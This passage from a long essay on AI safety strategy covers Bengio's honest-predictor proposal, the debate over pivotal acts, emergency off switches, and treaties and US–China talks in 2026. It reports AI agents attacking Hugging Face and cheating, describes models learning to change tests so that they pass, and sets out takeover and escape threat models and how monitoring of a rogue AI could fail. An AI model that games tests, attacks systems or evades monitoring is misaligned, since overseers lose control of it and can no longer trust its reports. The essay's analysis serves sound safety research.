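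Developers would then train the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions given all the data. The data would stay fixed during training. Nobody would reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happened after people read its answers. Developers could record those events and include them in the data for a later training run, but only as further observations to explain. This rule is demanding for a company, which would break it by keeping one version of the predictor because customers had made more money with it.

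Bengio and colleagues handle self-fulfilling predictions by separating the forecast from the decision to publish it. In the talks example, the predictor would estimate a 50% chance of a breakdown if 50% is announced and a 99% chance if 99% is announced. Ordinary software around the predictor, which they call a scaffold, would then choose which number to announce, using written rules that people can inspect. For example, it could pick the number with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers his sets as another rule for choosing the number.

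The scaffold would also contain a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it would use the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised that probability by more than a set amount. The system as a whole would therefore take consequences into account, but through rules that people wrote and could read.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

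Even if the ideal predictor is honest, training might stop at an imperfect one that is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if all its answers together, after the guardrail is applied, would raise the probability of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The baseline is a system that never answers. They judge the harm using the ideal predictor's probabilities, so a danger that nothing in the training data indicates doesn't count.

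Their main theorem says that at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Developers could get many different predictors by setting a network's numbers at random before training. If all these possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous predictors.

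The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *C* times what it was at the start, so it is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average over the groups, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion instead, the theorem allows a chance of 100%. The theorem is therefore useful only if *C* and *R* are small enough, and it doesn't prove that they are.

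The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in total, for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

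They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. The people most worried about hidden goals would reject that assumption, because a single tendency to help the chatbot cause harm could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that predictors with any such pattern are a tiny part of the space of possible predictors, however the pattern arises. That may be true of random networks, which can hardly predict anything. It is harder to judge for very accurate predictors, which random settings almost never produce and which might all need some ability to plan.

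The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for causing anything, including harm. To make this precise, Bengio and colleagues require training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap between futures that were equally probable beforehand. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts affect which way it goes. A predictor that treated up and down alike couldn't steer the number to +10 from both above and below, since it would have to steer just as hard towards −10. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many goals but not all. It also applies to the training process, and a half-trained predictor may break it by making lopsided errors.

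Several assumptions have only informal support so far:

| Assumption | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Software can mark every statement correctly by its source | A list of requirements, but no finished method |
| A question in the form reserved for facts gets an answer about facts, even in fields with few measurements or proofs | Plausibility arguments and suggestions for tests |
| With enough computing power, the predictor gets close to the ideal on the questions people ask | Assumed, though nobody can usually calculate the ideal exactly |
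| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy (small *R*) | An argument from geometry, not yet established for any specific danger |
| Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors (small *C*) | The absence of a reward for consequences |
| Many answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to a large risk | Developers must check this for each system |

Developers could test some of these claims by training many predictors separately and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small. Finding none would prove much less, because a rare pattern of mistakes is easy to miss.

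Readers who doubt the argument about *C* can still accept a weaker result in the same paper. If enough computing power brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the ideal, and the ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail, then the real one becomes safe in the limit. But this doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or whether the predictor is dangerous with less than that.

The paper doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. Such interactions matter because two counterfactual oracles can produce self-fulfilling predictions even if each is harmless alone. Bengio and colleagues also say that their guarantees don't stop anybody from building the predictor into an agent. They would put an agent's goals in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, but they leave the safety of such agents to future work. Their argument would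 no longer apply if developers instead trained the predictor itself by letting it act and rewarding the results.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio said that training an honest system only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. But nobody has yet shown that the new data processing works on the scale of a large language model. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because existing models have already learned to imitate people. The paper does suggest adapting an existing model as an experiment, to see whether the method makes it more honest.

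*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* argues that a Scientist AI couldn't reliably filter out every harmful request to a more powerful agent, and that if it were as capable as the agent, people would have little reason to use the agent. A commenter on the 2025 proposal pointed out that several theories may fit all the data and still disagree about things nobody has observed. A superhuman system might favour one of them for its own reasons, and people wouldn't notice. An ideal predictor couldn't do this, because its starting assumptions fix how much weight each theory gets, but a real predictor only approximates the ideal and could go wrong where people have nothing to check its answers against.

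### Are today's leading models still predictors?

Developers still begin by training a large language model to predict text, and at that stage "predictor" is a fair description. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that people like or for task attempts that a program marks as successful. Bengio and colleagues see reinforcement learning as a source of hidden agency, because it selects outputs for their effects.

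Suppose a fifth of the people who attempt a programming task write code that passes the tests, and one in a thousand cheats by changing the tests. A faithful predictor would pass honestly about 20% of the time and cheat about 0.1% of the time. By contrast, a model rewarded whenever the tests pass will learn to pass them far more often. Unless somebody detects the cheating, training will reinforce it too, and the model's behaviour will become a worse and worse guide to what people would have written.

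One can still describe such a model as predicting the next word, perhaps the next word of an imaginary programmer who always passes. But a critic of the 2025 proposal observed that almost any system looks like a non-agent from some point of view. One can describe a chess program as merely classifying moves by quality, but it is just as hard to beat.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested treating agency as a matter of degree. The scale runs from a system that developers train only on whether each output matches a fixed answer to one that takes many actions every second for years and gets its reward from a company's share price. The commenter put reinforcement learning for language models many steps below the share-price system, because the tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. On this scale, a model becomes more of an agent as developers train it on longer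 tasks with real tools.

The behaviour of recent models fits this picture better than pure prediction. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and some of Anthropic's research agents cheated, their actions could have led to a higher score. This doesn't prove that they have lasting goals, since a model can pursue a high score during one task and have no goals afterwards. Arbital had described a similar scenario, in which developers reward a system only for good results and the most successful versions turn out to plan internally, where nobody can easily see it.

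The analysis of conditioning therefore applies best to a model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A laboratory could keep a copy from that stage to use as a predictor, though it would be worse at long tasks and might still imitate human motives. Making up for the lost ability could require a much larger model and far more computing power. One commenter warned that this might bring back some of the agency, since a longer search for an accurate model is also more likely to find one that plans. He didn't know which effect would be larger and thought it might take experiments to find out.

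## Should one group plan such an act, or could many institutions achieve the same result?

A laboratory that solved every technical problem would still have to decide whether to use its AI against everyone else's. Critch thinks it shouldn't even plan to do so. In the first of his two 2022 posts, he agrees that careless projects are dangerous but denies that the first team with a safe AGI should therefore use it to build weapons against its rivals' hardware.

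He expects the plan to do damage long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to break into other companies' computers, or at least to work beside people who are. Other laboratories wouldn't want to cooperate with it. Its own staff would trust each other less as their numbers grew and some of them left for other companies. If the laboratory obtained a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence.

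People who left would also tell rivals about the plan. The rivals would fear for their property, and perhaps their safety, so they would hurry to build AGI first and take more risks. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would be nervous about employing such people, since one might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against him.

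Critch gives no example of a laboratory that tried this, and he was relieved that the leading ones didn't seem to share the philosophy. His argument is therefore a prediction about how people would behave, though quite a plausible one. It is harder to judge how much worse the race would get, because developers already race for money and prestige, and the fear of sabotage might add a lot or only a little.

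Critch also thinks the usual argument wrongly assumes that the company with the AGI has to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders with no stake in the race, who can then help bring in regulation. He calls it a pivotal process when many institutions each carry out part of a change that would be a pivotal act if one of them imposed it alone.

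### Emergency off switches

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example is a device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, without a nuclear explosion. He objects only to AGI developers planning and building such devices.

The second post expands this into an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies could each design, build or install part of it. Critch leaves open whether the finished system would be enough to make humanity safe. He claims that many institutions could build it more safely than one, because they would change the world piece by piece and cause less alarm.

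Yudkowsky replied to both posts. He thought the emergency off switch was obviously impossible in real life, and suggested that Critch first try something vastly simpler, such as getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. This is a reasonable test of political will, but governments could fail to restrict gain-of-function research and still succeed in restricting AI, especially since advanced AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make.

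His reply to the second post is harder to answer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague", and he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

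Other commenters described how the monitoring might fail. A detector that reacts to weak evidence will shut down computers everywhere, but one that requires strong evidence will miss a careful AI. An accurate detector would avoid both problems, but its makers would have to either get it right once and never change it, or keep updating it as AI changed. If they kept updating it, a rogue AI could attack the people who write the updates.

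An engineer in the same discussion thought good design could make the system hard to hack. The computers that read suspicious traffic could send only short, fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor, and people would review each alert before acting on it. But he pointed out that the system could fail without being hacked if it overlooked the AI. He also thought a "pulse emitter" would in practice be something like a missile with an unusual warhead. If a detector in the United States raised a false alarm about a computer in China, the response could look like an act of war.

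### Does the idea of a pivotal act make the problem harder?

Another commenter on Critch's second post was glad to add processes to the list of options, but he didn't want people to treat pivotal acts as something only villains discuss. If humanity turns out to need one, he would rather people spent decades thinking about it than improvised at the last minute. He also worried that extra steps and committees would slow careful projects, which he already expected to be slower than careless ones.

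He distinguished two meanings of "safer". A cautious policy may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests for the virus. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may avoid causing a catastrophe but then suffer one that somebody else causes.

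In a comment on Raemon's post about the meaning of "pivotal act", a critic argued that the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a safety system around that. The critic wanted people to look for pressures that could move many developers in the right direction. For example, companies may invest in alignment because aligned systems are better products.

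The critic's opponent answered that the tidy problem only seems harder because a concrete plan makes its difficulties visible. He argued that people with vague plans can stay optimistic without checking whether those plans would work. The critic challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, and his opponent replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the lack of earlier examples proves little.

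Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI will improve smoothly enough for people to learn from their failures. If one system jumps far ahead, protections designed for weaker systems could all fail together. The critic guessed that there was about a 2–5% chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. With human survival at stake, even that seems high enough to justify studying the idea.

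A comment on Critch's first post suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Someone who could build an aligned, all-powerful AI in a basement wouldn't need political support, and a ruler whom everyone on Earth obeyed wouldn't need AI. Realistic plans lie between these extremes, and a plan with less of one kind of power needs more of the other. So people who want to use only weak and fairly safe AI need a plan that depends heavily on political agreement.

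### Who would control the future?

Many people object that a pivotal act would give a few individuals far too much power over everyone else. Soares replies that competent worldwide cooperation would be better, but since it doesn't exist, the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He also thinks a committee would do the job badly.

Soares agrees that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. He wants the group to end the danger and then hand over the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place forever, and that it would also be one if any modern company, government or country did so.

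He is fairly optimistic that a successful group would give up its power. Its members would need to be unusually competent and sane to succeed at all, and he thinks such people are more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid that.

This is weak evidence about what would happen, because the researchers held these views before any of them had such power, and executives or governments might make the decision instead. An AI that reliably follows its operators' intentions will also follow a dictator's. Even sincere operators couldn't give up all their power at once, because they would have to keep enough to stop new rivals, perhaps for decades.

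They would also have to make at least one lasting moral choice. A reader of Soares's essay pointed out that leaving the future completely open would leave torture possible, while permanently ruling out torture would fix one of their own values in place. Most people would probably accept a ban on torture, but it would then be hard to say where the restrictions should stop and who should decide.

Another commenter on LessWrong thought that pivotal acts are an attempt to turn a political problem into a technical one. A rule against building AGI restricts what people are free to do, however cleverly somebody enforces it. One proposal is meant to limit the resulting concentration of power by dividing it. An international organisation would control the most powerful computers and models, but individual states could still monitor AI development and, in extreme cases, intervene on their own.

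### A weak attempt could start a war

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, expects developers to make AI that follows its owners' orders. But he doubts that the first AGI could disarm everyone else. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build nanobots that melt GPUs. It would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear conflict. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to try it, and more likely to start a nuclear war.

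The engineer who analysed the pulse emitters had earlier made a similar point about Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers, probably two governments, knew exactly what equipment they were attacking, yet by his estimate they destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges. Someone attacking every AI project would face many different systems, some with no internet connection, and the owners would have spare chips in storage.

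The engineer thought that building new kinds of machines would be even harder to hide. He estimated that finding a solution had taken less than 1% of the work on the engineering projects he knew, and making it function in the real world had taken the rest. A secret nanobot factory would need permits, contractors and parts that take months to arrive, and somebody would eventually talk about it. A reader answered that living things already copy themselves from simple ingredients, so an AI might design machines that do the same. The engineer replied that somebody would still have to build the first one. Another reader observed that a state wouldn't need to hide from its own government, but it would still have to worry about other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

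Herd also worries about what will happen if nobody acts. More and more people would own an AGI that could improve itself, and any of them could order it to hide, build up its strength and attack. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by attacking even though all would be better off if nobody did.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of attacking in any given year. With three owners, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is about 26%; with nine, it is about 60%. The 1% is only an illustration, and owners' decisions wouldn't really be independent. One commenter thought more owners might even be safer, because an attacker would have to face all the others. The nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided a nuclear war, but they can usually tell who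 launched an attack, which may not be possible if the attacker is a hidden AGI.

Another commenter said Herd's argument contradicted itself. If the first attacker wins, a careful group could also win by acting first, so a pivotal act can't be so difficult. Herd answered that an act could succeed and still kill many people. Careful people might therefore delay it until the weapons had become even worse, and somebody with bad intentions might act before them.

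None of the suggestions Herd received convinced him that the problem was solved. He now hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will realise how dangerous the situation is, stop AGI from spreading to new owners and share its benefits widely so that other governments agree. This would amount to a joint pivotal act by a few governments.

### Could ordinary defences hold?

Nobody would need to strike first if defenders could reliably stop an attack. Eli Tyre makes this point in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, using nanotechnology as his example. If defences against lethal nanomachines were as easy to build as the machines themselves, a group that got the technology first would have at least as much reason to build defences as to attack.

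Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Critch's first post that even an equally or more capable aligned AGI would not be enough to protect people from an out-of-control AGI trying to kill everyone. He thought they would also have to take aggressive measures that are now politically unthinkable, such as stopping anyone from building the hostile AGI. One of his reasons was that such an AGI might release self-replicating machines that consumed everything.

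In October 2022 Byrnes published a longer analysis of what it would take to defend the world. According to Herd, it focuses on attacks that a misaligned AGI could make soon after it appeared, before people had strengthened their networks and institutions, and above all on the danger that the AGI would trigger a full nuclear exchange. Herd considers this less likely than Byrnes does, because he expects the first AGIs to follow instructions and their owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

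One of Herd's readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields, and thought biotechnology came closest. But defenders have to succeed in every field that could produce a catastrophe. If an AGI could design an unstoppable disease, secure computers wouldn't protect anyone from it.

Defenders may also have less freedom to act than attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an aligned AI would have to obey its owners, who have to obey the law, so it might be unable to break into other people's computers to stop a hostile AI that had no such limits. If it broke the law, the public might react so strongly that the AI could continue only by taking over the world. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance when a defensive AI may intervene, but then the defence would again depend on political agreement.

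### Mutual sabotage

States might hold each other back without any of them winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival might lose control of its AI or use it as a weapon. The state would therefore disable the rival's project before it reached superintelligence. If every state expects this, none of them gains much by racing.

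Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less demanding than a pivotal act because states wouldn't need a superhuman AI or have to trust each other. They could use secret sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres, all of which they can already carry out. But MAIM would hold off the danger only while states kept watching each other and remained willing to attack. It would be least useful against small groups that no government was monitoring.

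*Against racing to AGI* accepts that successful deterrence would prevent a race, but warns that deterrence also risks military escalation. If laboratories became very good at protecting themselves from hacking and other sabotage, states could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The two sides could also disagree about how close a project was to superintelligence, and a government that attacked a harmless data centre by mistake might start a war.

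### From pivotal acts to treaties

MIRI still wants to end the acute risk period, but it now looks mainly to governments to do so. In 2023 it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Policymakers had started to discuss extinction from AI much more seriously and seemed more likely to act. A year later, MIRI was putting policy and communication ahead of technical alignment research, with the stated aim of persuading major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI.

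Two people who had favoured AI-enabled pivotal acts came to similar conclusions in a discussion on LessWrong. One had hoped to use AGI to emulate researchers without interfering with anybody else. He no longer thought people could solve alignment soon enough, and wanted to stop AI development while researchers looked for ways to make humans more intelligent. The other also preferred international bans on dangerous technology, but wondered how anyone would know that the peaceful approach had failed before it was too late to try another.

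MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* considers four ways in which countries might respond to advanced AI. It favours first building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that countries would need to restrict dangerous AI together, and later using it to halt the most advanced work. MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its main rules:

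- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). This is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.
- Inspectors must approve and monitor any training above 10²² FLOP.
- Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, or about $500,000 worth of hardware, must move them to monitored facilities.
- Countries must restrict research that would make AI much more capable or make the treaty harder to verify.

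The United States and China would run the treaty at first, and perhaps permanently, through a council that decides unanimously. They could order inspections at short notice and would use their own intelligence services to look for cheating. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and cooperate while the others made sure it couldn't go on to build a superintelligence.

If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence, the treaty also allows members to impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out limited cyberattacks or military strikes. They must explain their reasons publicly, minimise other harm and stop once the dangerous work has stopped. The council would review whether each strike was necessary and proportionate.

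These rules answer several of Yudkowsky's questions to Critch by specifying who may use force and when. They would also make an attack more legitimate than one by a private laboratory. However, two governments would have great power over everybody else's AI, and public rules wouldn't make it safe to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country that refused to join.

MIRI argues that the treaty could work even without such countries, as long as its members controlled the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for now because production depends on very few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims that the plan would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but accepts that technical advances could weaken it and that the political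 will doesn't yet exist.

Some readers objected that the treaty has no plan for ending the halt. They compared it with Plan A, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. A defender of the treaty answered that its council could relax the rules once developers showed convincing evidence of safety, and that people would be better able to make that decision later. This is reasonable, but the treaty would not guarantee that anyone used the extra time well. Members would also have to resist commercial pressure to approve systems too early.

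Other proposals would restrict AI less. Otto Barten, who called for a better version of the pivotal act in an August 2025 post in LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* collection, has also worked on a conditional treaty. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes strict oversight of any AI project that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would examine the models and the developers' security and management, and could pause any project with unacceptable risks. Development could otherwise continue, so the treaty might be easier to negotiate than a general halt. But it would be only as reliable as the institutes' tests, and a capable AI might recognize them as tests.

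### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

The United States and China made the clearest progress. In September they announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the talks aren't specifically about systems that surpass people in every field.

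US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries plan to use the talks to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Shared testing methods could help them agree on what counts as dangerous, which they would need to do before agreeing on limits.

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, it covers only their armed forces' use of AI, not what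 their laboratories build.

Public pressure has also grown. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories of a 2025 open letter on superintelligence as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both the left and the right. In November 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of the technology.

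| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Could it end the acute risk period? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on superintelligence | No | No, but it could build support for laws |
| US–China talks | They commit both sides to talk, with no limits on development | No, but they could lead to a treaty |
| US–China incident channel | Both sides have agreed to set it up | No, though it could keep an accident from becoming a war |
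| Understanding on military AI | Not in writing | No, since laboratories could still build anything |
| Call in Congress for a pause and a ban | No, unless Congress passes a law | Not alone, because other countries could continue |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Not unless countries adopt it | Possibly, if it lasted until people could build superintelligence safely |

These events give Critch's view some support. He expected people outside the laboratories to begin to act once they saw what AI could do. In 2026 the two leading AI powers started to cooperate, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules. But many institutions can take part and still act too slowly. None of the events in the table that have already happened would prevent a laboratory from training a dangerous system tomorrow.

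MIRI describes how countries could adopt its treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking advanced chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Next, they would negotiate limits that each could verify. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the September announcement contains no promise to report training runs or limit them. According to VOA, Trump said at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
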